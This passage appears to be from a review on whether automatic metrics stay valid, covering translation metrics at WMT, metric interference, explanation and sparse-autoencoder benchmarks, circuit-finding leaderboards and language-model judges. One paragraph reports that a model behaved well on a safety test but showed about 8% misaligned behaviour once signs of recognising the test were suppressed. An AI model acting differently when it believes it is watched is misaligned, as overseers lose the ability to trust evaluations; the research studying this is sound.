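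A year later Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, argued that the usual way of judging metrics was itself unreliable. The correlations depend heavily on which translations are in the comparison, and outliers, systems far better or worse than the rest, often make a metric look more accurate than it is. Six invented systems show how:

| System | Metric score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
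| A | 34 | 71 |
| B | 33 | 73 |
| C | 32 | 70 |
| D | 31 | 74 |
| E | 30 | 72 |
| F | 12 | 40 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.97 across all six systems but -0.30 without system F. The metric separates the terrible system from the five decent ones but doesn't help in choosing among them. Kendall's tau, which depends only on rank order, changes less, from 0.20 to -0.20. WMT's official results used Pearson correlations for years, so a few bad systems could make a metric look excellent.

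The fall that Ma and colleagues found is therefore partly due to starting values that were too high. Range restriction and chance also contribute, because the best systems are similar and few. With five systems, a random order gives a negative tau 41% of the time.

Mathur and colleagues also looked at how large a gain on a metric has to be before people see a difference. With a lower threshold, researchers accept more gains that human raters do not confirm but reject fewer that raters would have confirmed. Lavie and colleagues calculated two such thresholds from the 2025 ratings. If one system leads another by 0.87 BLEU points, there is an 80% chance that the lead is statistically significant on BLEU itself. The lead has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that the human ratings also differ significantly. For COMET, a newer metric described below, the thresholds are 0.0041 and 0.017. A gain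 of 1.5 BLEU points is therefore likely to be statistically significant on BLEU, but people may well not notice it.

Summarisation has the same problem. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, compared only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differ by the small amounts usually seen in practice. For these pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between human judgements and ROUGE, the standard overlap score for summaries, was close to zero.

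### The results of 2025 and 2026

WMT now tests three main kinds of metric. Overlap metrics count the words (BLEU) or characters (chrF) that a translation shares with a reference translation. Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings from earlier years. COMET22, for example, was trained mostly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, and compares a translation with both the source text and a reference. COMETKiwi22 is similar but needs no reference. The third kind is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate the translation.

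The organisers measure agreement by soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they run a statistical test on the human ratings. The resulting p-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is, and around 0.5 if the ratings do not separate them. They run the same test on the metric's scores and give the metric a credit of

1 - |p(human) - p(metric)|

If the two p-values are 0.02 and 0.10, the credit is 0.92. If they are 0.45 and 0.60, the two measures rank the systems in opposite orders, but neither ordering is well supported, so the credit is still 0.85. For a confident mistake, such as 0.02 against 0.95, the credit is only 0.07. The final figure is the average credit over all pairs of systems.

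A useless metric scores about 0.5 on this scale, not 0. As a check, Lavie and colleagues included a metric computed from the source text alone, without the translation. It scored 0.509.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its latest translation models, reproduces some of the 2026 results. The table compares them with the 2025 averages for the 14 language pairs that had references.

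| Metric | Kind | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring language model | Prompted | 0.849 (GPT-4.1) | 0.924 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |
| chrF | Overlap | 0.789 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a variant of BLEU | Overlap | 0.784 | 0.885 |
| COMET22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.724 |

The order is the same in both years. Plain BLEU, which is missing from the 2026 figures, scored 0.770 in 2025. Lavie and colleagues also calculated ordinary pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as humans do. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is twice this share minus 1, which gives 2025 values of 0.70 for GPT-4.1, 0.53 for BLEU and 0.40 for COMET22.

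BLEU's decline has therefore been uneven. Learned metrics had done well in recent rounds, including 2024, and Lavie and colleagues still encourage researchers to move on from overlap scores. Yet in 2025 overlap scores beat the best-known learned metrics. They even beat language models at comparing translations of the same passage, which surprised the organisers. In 2026 language models led on single passages too. BLEU still ranks systems much better than chance, but better options now exist.

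COMETKiwi22 was among the best reference-free metrics in 2022. In 2025 the same program, unchanged, was barely better than the metric that does not use the translation at all. The decline must therefore have come from the material it scored or the ratings used to check it. It did much better again in 2026, so its poor result in 2025 was at least partly due to the conditions of that round.

*North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, cites the weak results of 2025 as evidence that two leading learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation.

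### Why the yearly figures are hard to compare

Soft pairwise accuracy rose for every metric in the table between 2025 and 2026, but this does not mean that the metrics became more valid. Apart from the language model in the top row, they were the same programs in both years, and almost everything else changed:

- **Languages.** The metrics competition went from three language pairs in 2024 to 16 in 2025, among them English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai. WMT (2026) lists 21, and the 2026 figures above cover eight priority pairs.
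- **Texts.** In 2025 the organisers used a program to pick passages that would be hard to translate. The passages were also longer than before, so there were fewer of them.
- **Ratings.** For 14 language pairs in 2025, raters marked errors and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, a formula computed the score from the marked errors, usually subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In 2026 WMT switched to *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which a rater evaluates several translations at once.
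- **References.** Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch. For 2026, WMT announced that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected. An overlap score might then favour systems that resemble the one behind the reference.

New ratings alone can change how well a metric appears to perform. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) provides the clearest evidence. It keeps the metrics and translations from WMT's 2020 round and compares the original ratings with new ones by experts who marked individual errors. The metrics' rankings of systems agreed better with the expert ratings than with the original ratings. Comparing one year's original ratings with the next year's expert ratings would therefore have shown an improvement that had nothing to do with the metrics or the systems. The metrics did much worse when the researchers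 added human translations to the systems being ranked.

In 2025 the organisers used automatic metrics to help decide which systems people would rate. If those metrics badly underrate a good system, it may never reach the raters, and the mistake goes unrecorded. The raters also saw only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. This saved effort and made differences easier to find, but it probably makes the systems look less alike than they are on ordinary text.

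As translation systems improve, some of their translations become better than the reference. In three of the 2025 language pairs, including English to Chinese, human raters placed the reference only around the middle of the ranking, but in five others they ranked it alone at the top. The soft pairwise accuracy of both BLEU and chrF was 0.15 lower in the three pairs with weak references than in the five with strong ones, while COMET22's was only 0.04 lower. The pairs also differ in other ways, since several language models that use no reference did better in the group of three. But weak references plausibly contributed to the lower accuracy of BLEU and chrF, because overlap metrics penalise every departure from the reference, even an improvement. Such metrics can therefore become less valid as systems improve, even if nobody has tuned a system to them.

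### Systems that use a metric to choose their output

Many translation systems now use metrics while translating, to choose among several candidate translations of each sentence. In reranking, a reference-free metric such as COMETKiwi22 scores each candidate, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the metric scores each candidate using all the others as references, and the system outputs the one with the highest average score. This tends to pick a translation similar to most of the other candidates, as far as the metric can measure similarity.

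Both methods can produce better translations, but they also select for the metric's errors, as in regressional Goodhart. Because this selection happens on every sentence, the errors tend to be in the same direction and do not cancel out over a long test.

The earlier example of choosing the best-scoring of ten systems also applies to choosing the best-scoring of ten candidate translations of a sentence. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is 7.7 points, of which 4.9 are real quality and 2.8 are error. Averaging over a thousand sentences does not reduce this expected error.

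A second metric will measure the correct gain of 4.9 points if its errors are independent of the first metric's. But developers train most learned metrics on much the same ratings and often build them on the same language model. If the second metric's errors are as large as the first's and correlate with them at 0.7, it will measure a gain of 6.9 points. Both metrics would then rank this system above a rival that produces a single translation per sentence and gains 6 points of real quality, even though human raters would prefer the rival.

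Studies of real systems have found this pattern. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) reports that learned metrics, compared with human ratings, overrate translations that a system chose using the same metric or another learned metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second source of the problem in training. Developers often use a metric to filter out poor training examples, and the finished system then produces the kind of translation that the metric scores highly. Pombal and colleagues call both cases metric interference. They found that it strongly distorts the scores of individual translations, even on metrics that nobody used for tuning, so switching to a related metric for evaluation is not a safe fix.

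In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), WMT's organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. They said the human ranking would replace it.

Lavie and colleagues then estimated the effect on the metrics competition by recalculating each metric's agreement with the human ratings. They included only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

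| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 (learned) | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET22 (learned) | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi22 (learned, no reference) | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-cand (learned, sees only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Command R7B (small language model) | 0.568 | 0.478 |

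COMET22 gains 0.06, equivalent to about 0.12 in Kendall's tau, and matches BLEU. BLEU and chrF, which few developers still optimise for, hardly change. COMET22 may therefore have trailed BLEU in 2025 only because some systems were tuned to COMET or similar metrics.

This is good evidence of metric overfitting, although it comes from a comparison and not an experiment. The systems that Lavie and colleagues removed may differ from the rest in other ways, such as size. Command R7B's agreement fell by 0.09, which tuning is unlikely to explain, so a change this large can have other causes. Tuning is still the most likely explanation for COMET22, because the other COMET variants also gained while the overlap scores stayed the same.

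Sentinel-cand gained the most. Its input doesn't include the source text, so it can't measure whether a translation is correct, and few teams would tune a system to it. But it has the same base model as COMET22 and was also trained on WMT ratings. Tuned systems may produce a smooth style that earns high scores from this whole family of metrics, regardless of what the source text means. COMETKiwi22 gained little, so tuning explains only a small part of its poor results that year.

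Language models that rate translations could suffer the same interference, because developers have started to build systems with their help. Tencent's team used two language models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to rate translations, and intended the ratings both to measure progress and to guide the development of its own models. Among the systems that reason before translating, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with an average of 94.1, two points ahead of the next. When an unrelated model did the rating, it came fourth, though the first four were within 0.6 points of one another. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no such advantage. Nobody had people rate these translations, so it remains possible that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash deserved first place.

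### The same score can mean different things for different systems

Metric interference is one way that the relationship between a metric's scores and quality can differ between systems. Researchers usually judge a metric by its correlation with human ratings, which assumes that this relationship is the same for all systems. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) examine this assumption in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*. They plot the average human rating at each xCOMET score for Chinese-to-English translations from WMT 2023, and derive a measure of how much the relationship depends on the system.

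Suppose that when a metric gives a translation 80 points, people rate it 75 if it comes from system A and 68 if it comes from system B. For both systems, each further point on the metric goes with one more point from the raters, so the metric is equally good at separating each system's better translations from its worse ones. But if A averages 80 on the metric and B averages 84, the metric ranks B higher, while people rate A at 75 and B at 72 on average. Testing on more sentences would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

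The ranking is right only if the metric's scores are too high or too low by about the same amount for every system. New kinds of system can break this condition even when nobody has tuned them to the metric. In 2025 some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task asked for Cyrillic, and raters gave many of these translations almost no points. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that a first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater achieved an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and COMET22 only 42%. COMET22 was trained on ratings of older systems, which may rarely have made this mistake. The automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation also missed the problem.

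### From translation to explanations

The statistical results apply to any leaderboard. Joint-F1 could rank a varied set of question-answering systems well and still fail among the leaders, as ROUGE does for summaries. The HotpotQA study found a similar decline among later systems, though it covered far fewer systems. Explanation scores are also likely to be system-dependent. IRC, the HotpotQA system that returns an extra sentence, has a low fact-F1 relative to how helpful it is, so the same fact-F1 probably indicates a different level of helpfulness for IRC than for its rivals.

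Metric interference should also occur with explanations wherever a system generates several and keeps the one with the best automatic score. Averaging over the test questions would not remove the inflation, and related metrics would probably be inflated too. Interference becomes more likely as researchers use language models to rate free-text explanations, since a team can train its system on one model's ratings while the leaderboard uses another model trained on similar data. The evidence from translation makes this a reasonable worry, but no study described here has measured it for explanations.

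Other parts of the translation record are harder to apply to explanations. A rater who knows both languages can judge a translation because its quality depends on two texts the rater can read. Human ratings cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful, so even if an explanation leaderboard had as many raters as WMT, their ratings would show only how plausible or useful the explanations are.

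References are also more dependable in translation than in explanation. The source text limits what a correct translation can say, whereas people can justify the same answer with different facts. The HotpotQA annotators disagreed about which sentences to mark, and readers found the annotators' selections no more usable than those of several systems. If overlap scores lose accuracy once system output is as good as the reference, as BLEU seems to, explanation scores may lose accuracy sooner.

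Human ratings are noisy in both fields. Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. WMT can tolerate such noise because it averages over many passages and repeats the evaluation every year with new systems. This repetition revealed COMETKiwi22's collapse in 2025 and its partial recovery a year later. HotpotQA's systems have been evaluated in only one such human study, with five raters per system, so nobody knows whether a second would find the same decline.

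## Comparisons between explanation metrics on newer benchmarks

WMT's organisers check translation metrics against new human ratings every year, but nobody does this for explanation metrics. Researchers more often compare the metrics with one another. They apply several explanation methods to the same models and inputs, score every explanation with every metric, and check whether the metrics rank the methods the same way. These comparisons need only computing time, so they can be far larger than the human studies.

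### What agreement between metrics can show

If two metrics measure quality with independent errors, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with quality. For example, two metrics that each correlate at 0.8 with quality would correlate at 0.64 with each other. But the errors are often related. If both metrics give higher scores to smaller highlights, they can correlate perfectly while measuring only size.

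Disagreement is more informative. If two metrics have a correlation of c, they cannot both correlate with quality at more than

√( (1 + c) / 2 )

If two metrics are uncorrelated, they can't both have a correlation above 0.71 with the property they are supposed to measure. If the correlation between them is -0.5, that limit falls to 0.5. The limit doesn't show which metric is at fault, and it applies only if both are supposed to measure the same property, since a faithful explanation can reasonably score badly on simplicity.

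In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine real explanation methods and three deliberately bad ones, such as random heat maps. Some metrics correlated so highly that they may be redundant. The bad methods exposed limits in how reliably the metrics rank methods, which agreement between metrics alone would not have shown.

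### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

The largest comparison of this kind is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods for marking the parts of an input that mattered to a model, and 20 metrics for evaluating those methods. The inputs are images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent a shape as a set of points. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure whether explanations stay stable under small changes, and three measure complexity.

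The faithfulness metrics often contradict one another. The table shows how some of them rank two related methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LRP attention, among all 17 on images. LRP traces a prediction back through the model's layers. LRP attention combines this with the attention weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

| Faithfulness metric | Rank of LRP | Rank of LRP attention |
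|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 14 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | 15 | 1 |
| ROAD | 16 | 1 |
| Iterative removal of features | 11 | 16 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 17 |

A researcher could present either method as the best or nearly the worst by choosing a different metric. The 11 ranks of LRP attention have a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random.

Sufficiency here measures whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same prediction, unlike ERASER's score of the same name. Its correlation with ROAD across the methods, calculated from the published ranks, is about -0.7, so the two cannot both correlate with faithfulness at more than about 0.39. The attention methods work only on transformers, so their ranks are harder to compare with the others, but the correlation is still about -0.5 without them.

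Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics' ranks for each method were closer together than random ranks. For four methods, they were closer in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. For three others, including Expected Gradients, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. The test has little power with so few metrics per property, so a negative result does not prove that the metrics disagree.

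The three complexity metrics agreed almost completely, but Klein and colleagues doubt that they are right. All three treat each pixel separately and favour explanations that mark very few pixels. They therefore rate heat maps that highlight one compact region as complex, although these look simpler to a person than scattered dots. Comparing the metrics with each other cannot reveal this error because all three share it.

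Metrics can also agree because of a fault in the calculation. On the medical scans, three faithfulness metrics produce the same ranking of all 17 methods, mostly in the order in which the paper lists them. These metrics probably produced tied or missing scores, and the software then sorted the methods by their position in the list.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranks consistently high on faithfulness and stability. It ranks lower on faithfulness for point clouds, where its average rank is 8.0 out of 14, tied for eighth. LIME has the best average faithfulness rank on point clouds, although it is among the worst methods on images.

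VXAI, a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, covers more metrics but did not run them, so it cannot show how often they agree. Of its 41 groups of metrics, 18 directly address how well an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Only two have published uses for free-text explanations, although the reviewers think 15 more could be adapted. They also warn of circularity in methods that generate explanations by maximising a metric. For example, many programs for counterfactual explanations search for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, so scoring them on how small the change is mostly confirms that the search worked.

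### Sparse autoencoders and their usual scores

As a language model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will match a concept people can recognise.

Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so developers of sparse autoencoders have mostly relied on two proxies, sparsity and reconstruction. Sparsity is the average number of latents active at once, where fewer is better. Reconstruction is how well the original activations can be recovered from those latents. One common measure of reconstruction replaces the original activations with the reconstructed ones and checks how much worse the model predicts text. If the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations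 set to zero, and 2.4 with the reconstructed activations, the autoencoder has recovered (10.0 - 2.4) / (10.0 - 2.0) = 95% of the loss.

Optimizing for both proxies, accurate reconstruction and few active latents, can make the latents harder to interpret. Suppose one latent stands for "mammal" and another for "pig", so a text about pigs activates both. If the "pig" latent also encodes that a pig is a mammal, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation just as well with only that latent active. The "mammal" latent then means "mammal, except pigs". This is called feature absorption, and it can leave a latent with exceptions that nobody would expect from its name. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent at a time, but explain nothing.

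Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight kinds of score. Besides the usual proxies, these include absorption and several tests of whether latents match known concepts:

- **Sparse probing** predicts a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from only a few latents.
- **RAVEL** changes one fact through the latents, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others stay the same.
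- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting a few latents.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents for one class and checks that the classifiers for other classes still work.

Better reconstruction often came without better results on these tests:

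| Comparison | Usual proxies | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka design against BatchTopK | BatchTopK is first of seven designs and Matryoshka fifth when fewer than 100 latents are active | Matryoshka is best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP in the typical sparsity range |
| Gated design against p-anneal | Gated reconstructs better | P-anneal has less absorption |
| 65,000 latents against 4,000 | The larger dictionary reconstructs better | Absorption worsens for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR worsens for most |

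Matryoshka autoencoders learn broad and narrow concepts at separate levels, which probably explains why they show less feature absorption. Their advantage on spurious correlation removal (SCR) did not appear in a much smaller language model.

Karvonen and colleagues consider most of the benchmark's tasks relevant to existing practical problems, although some, such as sparse probing and absorption, are diagnostic. They also report that methods without an autoencoder did better on several of these tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites one study in which classifiers built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy, and another in which simple prompting steered a model's behaviour more effectively than latents did. Years of improvement on sparsity and reconstruction had therefore not made sparse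 autoencoders better than simpler alternatives.

### An audit of SAEBench's scores

If the newer tests in SAEBench are poor measures, their disagreement with reconstruction means less. Chanin checked six of them in three ways. He first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. He then scored autoencoders repeatedly during training, when a good measure of quality should rise. Finally, he trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, to compare three of the tests with the true answer.

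The table combines the first and last checks. The smallest reliable difference is how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, when each is scored once, for noise to be an unlikely explanation. Known quality is how closely the learned features match the true ones.

| Score | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with known quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
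| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | -0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

With 500 latents deleted, SCR gives worse autoencoders higher scores. Even with 10 deleted, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which returns the true features exactly, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation in the table looks acceptable, but it was even stronger (0.71) on features that the autoencoders were too small to learn, and it should not be. With 10 latents deleted, its correlation on learnable features was -0.03. Both scores also fell during training when 500 latents were deleted, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse.

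This weakens part of the case for the Matryoshka design, because SCR and TPP are two of the five tests it led. Karvonen and colleagues focused on the setting with 20 deleted latents, for which Chanin's main results give no correlation with known quality. The Matryoshka design's lead in sparse probing and RAVEL has firmer support. Chanin did not audit the absorption score.

The metrics agreed less when they ranked similar autoencoders. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four deliberately different autoencoders and 0.08 for four versions of the Matryoshka design. Range restriction would produce such a drop even if nobody had tuned an autoencoder to a metric. Developers mostly compare similar versions, where the metrics agree least. Among the Matryoshka versions, sparse probing scores with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of -0.4, so they could not both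 have correlated above 0.55 with quality. With only four autoencoders, however, a correlation of that size often occurs by chance.

The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. With five latents, a difference of only 0.008 between two single runs is enough to tell two autoencoders apart, but the test still did not separate the Matryoshka versions easily. A score can also saturate well before the tool it measures is perfect. On the artificial data, ordinary sparse probing with 16 latents was above 99% accurate for almost every autoencoder, although their known quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

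### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) ranks methods that explain how a language model performs a task. In one track, methods must find a circuit, the set of internal components and connections responsible for the behaviour. A typical task is to complete "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann". To test a circuit, a program replaces everything outside it with the values the model computes for an altered input, then checks whether the model still scores the right answer above the wrong one.

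Let m be the strength of that preference. The faithfulness of a circuit is

(m for the circuit - m for an empty circuit) / (m for the full model - m for an empty circuit)

If the full model's preference is 4, the empty circuit's is 0 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might reach 6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.5. MIB's performance ratio treats this higher value as better. Its second score, circuit-model distance, gets worse as faithfulness moves away from 1 in either direction, because a circuit that outperforms the model does not describe it accurately. Both scores cover nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the components.

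MIB also includes an artificial model that researchers trained to perform the task through a known circuit, so a program can compare a method's answer with the correct one. The figures below come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). All the methods except random choice are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates how much each connection matters.

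| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance on a real model, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimised values as replacements | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| EAP, values from an altered input | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| EAP with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.02 |
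| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Both measures rank the same method first and give random choice a clearly poor score, but their rankings of the five real methods have a Kendall's tau of -0.2. The distance score may favour methods that use altered inputs, because the test also uses them. The artificial model may also work differently from Qwen-2.5. Its mechanism is known, so explanations of it can be checked definitively, but five methods are too few to show how well the results carry over to other models.

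The standings published in November 2025 include eight new circuit methods from three teams. The best entries combined several older methods or removed connections whose effects were inconsistent. Of the two scores, one team had the strongest results on distance and another on the performance ratio. On the name task with GPT-2, eight old and new methods had distances of 0.02 or 0.03, so that part of the leaderboard is close to saturation. Results also varied greatly between models. One new method reached 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5.

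A second track tests how well methods locate a particular variable in a model, such as the continent a city is on. Researchers submit a featurizer, a program that converts activations into features, and the benchmark checks whether changing a feature changes the model's answer as expected. One team raised the average success rate for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% with a non-linear featurizer. Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive featurizer can learn to compute the variable itself and so find features that the model doesn't use. They call for more checks before treating such gains as better explanations. A higher score achieved this way would be metric overfitting, and a private test set would not prevent it, because the featurizer could compute the variable for new examples too.

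### Language models as judges

SAEBench also uses a language model to score written descriptions of latents. The model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description, such as "words about ferries". It then receives new texts and predicts from the description which ones will activate the latent. If it predicts 17 of 20 texts correctly, the score is 0.85.

This score measures how useful a description is to the judge, but people may find the same description too vague or too technical. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss what researchers learn by examining latents themselves. The score also does not reliably distinguish designs. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features scored as well as trained ones. Repeating the test with new random seeds changed the score very little, so a score can be stable without showing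 whether training achieved anything.

The best language-model judges agreed with people more closely than older scores did in both the 2025 review of scores for generated text and the 2025 and 2026 translation rounds described earlier. Their level of agreement varied widely, however, and neither source shows how well current judges rate explanations.

Replacing the judge changes the measuring instrument, even if the prompt and the scale stay the same. Suppose a leaderboard used judge A in 2025 and judge B in 2026:

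| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Best system of 2025 | 70 | 78 |
| Best system of 2026 | 71 | 76 |

The leaderboard would show 70 for 2025 and 76 for 2026, an apparent gain of six points. Judge A scores the new system only one point higher than the old one, and judge B scores it two points lower. Subtracting a constant from judge B's scores cannot fix this, because the judges differ by eight points on one system and five on the other. Only human ratings of both systems could show which judge is more accurate.

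When a new model replaces the old one as judge, organisers can detect a change in scoring if they keep old explanations and have both models score them. They can't do this if a company withdraws the old model or updates it under the same name. A fixed program, such as the translation metric COMETKiwi22, avoids the problem.

### Repeated measurements and snapshots

None of these comparisons tracks how well a metric agrees with human judgement over several years. LATEC and SAEBench each compare many explanations at a single point in time, and VXAI counts metrics published up to January 2025. Chanin followed the same scores over time, but only while individual autoencoders were training. Those measurements can reveal a bad score, but they don't show what happens when competing teams try to raise it.

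MIB comes closest to a repeated measurement, because its organisers scored the new entries with the same metrics as the original methods. The entries came within months from only four teams across both tracks. If scores keep rising, the leaderboard will show progress on its own metrics, but without human ratings it cannot show whether people understand the models better.

### Whether practical tasks make better targets

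The weak results of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks have led to a dispute over how to judge interpretability research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for using proxy tasks, which can be measured on current models and stand in for a larger goal, such as making future AI systems safe. Under this approach, researchers test whether a tool helps with the task and use the simplest one that does.

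The main advantage of testing on a task is that it allows comparison with methods that use no interpretability. If logistic regression detects harmful requests better than a classifier built on latents, the latents have not helped, however good their reconstruction is. A reconstruction error of 5% does not allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the missing 5% contains.

Supporters also point to a standard test in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour. When researchers altered the model's activations to suppress signs that it recognised it was being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers got this practically important result with only a partial understanding of the model, although altering activations can also affect behaviour in other ways.

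A proxy task can become a target like any other score. Researchers may find techniques that work on the task but not on the larger goal, which concerns future systems that nobody can test yet. The DeepMind team recommends regularly looking for flaws in a proxy task and replacing it when it stops tracking the goal, but this leaves open how researchers would notice that it had stopped.

SCR shows that a practical origin does not make a score valid. It began as a demonstration that deleting latents could remove a gender bias from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a general score, which later proved unreliable, apparently without anyone having tried to exploit it.

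Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose keeping automatic metrics but treating each one as a hypothesis about a specific task. For example, researchers would first test whether people find more model errors when explanations score higher on stability, and would use stability as a substitute for further studies of that task only if they do.

Few researchers run such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. The classifications are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

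Researchers also disagree about how much work should have to pass such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work that aims mainly to understand models scientifically, and direct their criticism at methods that promise to help users. Defenders of curiosity-driven research go further and argue that scientists such as Darwin could not have named the practical benefit of their work in advance. The DeepMind team accepts exploration but wants researchers to limit how long they explore before testing their ideas on a task.

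## Remedies and how well they have been tested

A user study can show that a score is valid for certain systems and users, but both change over time. Schuff and colleagues therefore recommend retesting proxy scores periodically, especially when the users change or when the correlations between users' ratings change. A new leaderboard has too few systems to test the score at all, so the researchers allow an initial period in which organisers have to assume that the score is reasonable.

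### Retesting scores against people

Retesting can detect validity drift from any cause, but it takes many systems. Fisher's z-transformation gives an estimate of how many. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ × ln( (1 + r) / (1 - r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n - 3) for n independent systems. A correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.867 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.310, a difference of 0.558. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, it has to be 2.80 times its standard error. With n systems in each period, this gives

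n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / 0.558)² ≈ 53.4

or 54 systems per period. Smaller falls require many more:

| Fall in correlation | Systems per period |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0 | 24 |
| 0.7 to 0.3 | 54 |
| 0.7 to 0.5 | 159 |

Even the whole HotpotQA distractor leaderboard has too few entries for two groups of 54. Systems built on the same language model also tend to share faults, so 54 entries may give less information than 54 independent systems.

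These figures assume that each system's average rating contains no error. Suppose instead that, with five raters per system, the averages vary as much from rating error as from real differences in quality. The observed correlations then shrink from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.49 and 0.21, and researchers need 150 systems per period. With twenty raters per system, they need only 78. That takes about twice as many raters in total (1,560 instead of 750), but raters are easier to find than systems. Adding more raters lowers the requirement further, but never below 54 systems.

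Choosing systems of widely different quality avoids range restriction, but a few very poor systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, as they did in translation. Organisers would therefore need a similar spread of quality in every period, and should also report the correlation for the leading systems alone.

Rating a fixed set of old systems again whenever new systems are rated helps identify why a score's correlation with human ratings has changed. Suppose joint-F1 correlated at 0.7 with ratings of the old systems, and a new panel rates the same saved explanations. If the correlation is now 0.3, the new panel judges differently or the difference is due to chance. If it is still 0.7 for the old systems but 0.3 for the new ones, the new systems are the more likely cause. Because the old explanations are saved, rating them again takes only the raters' time.

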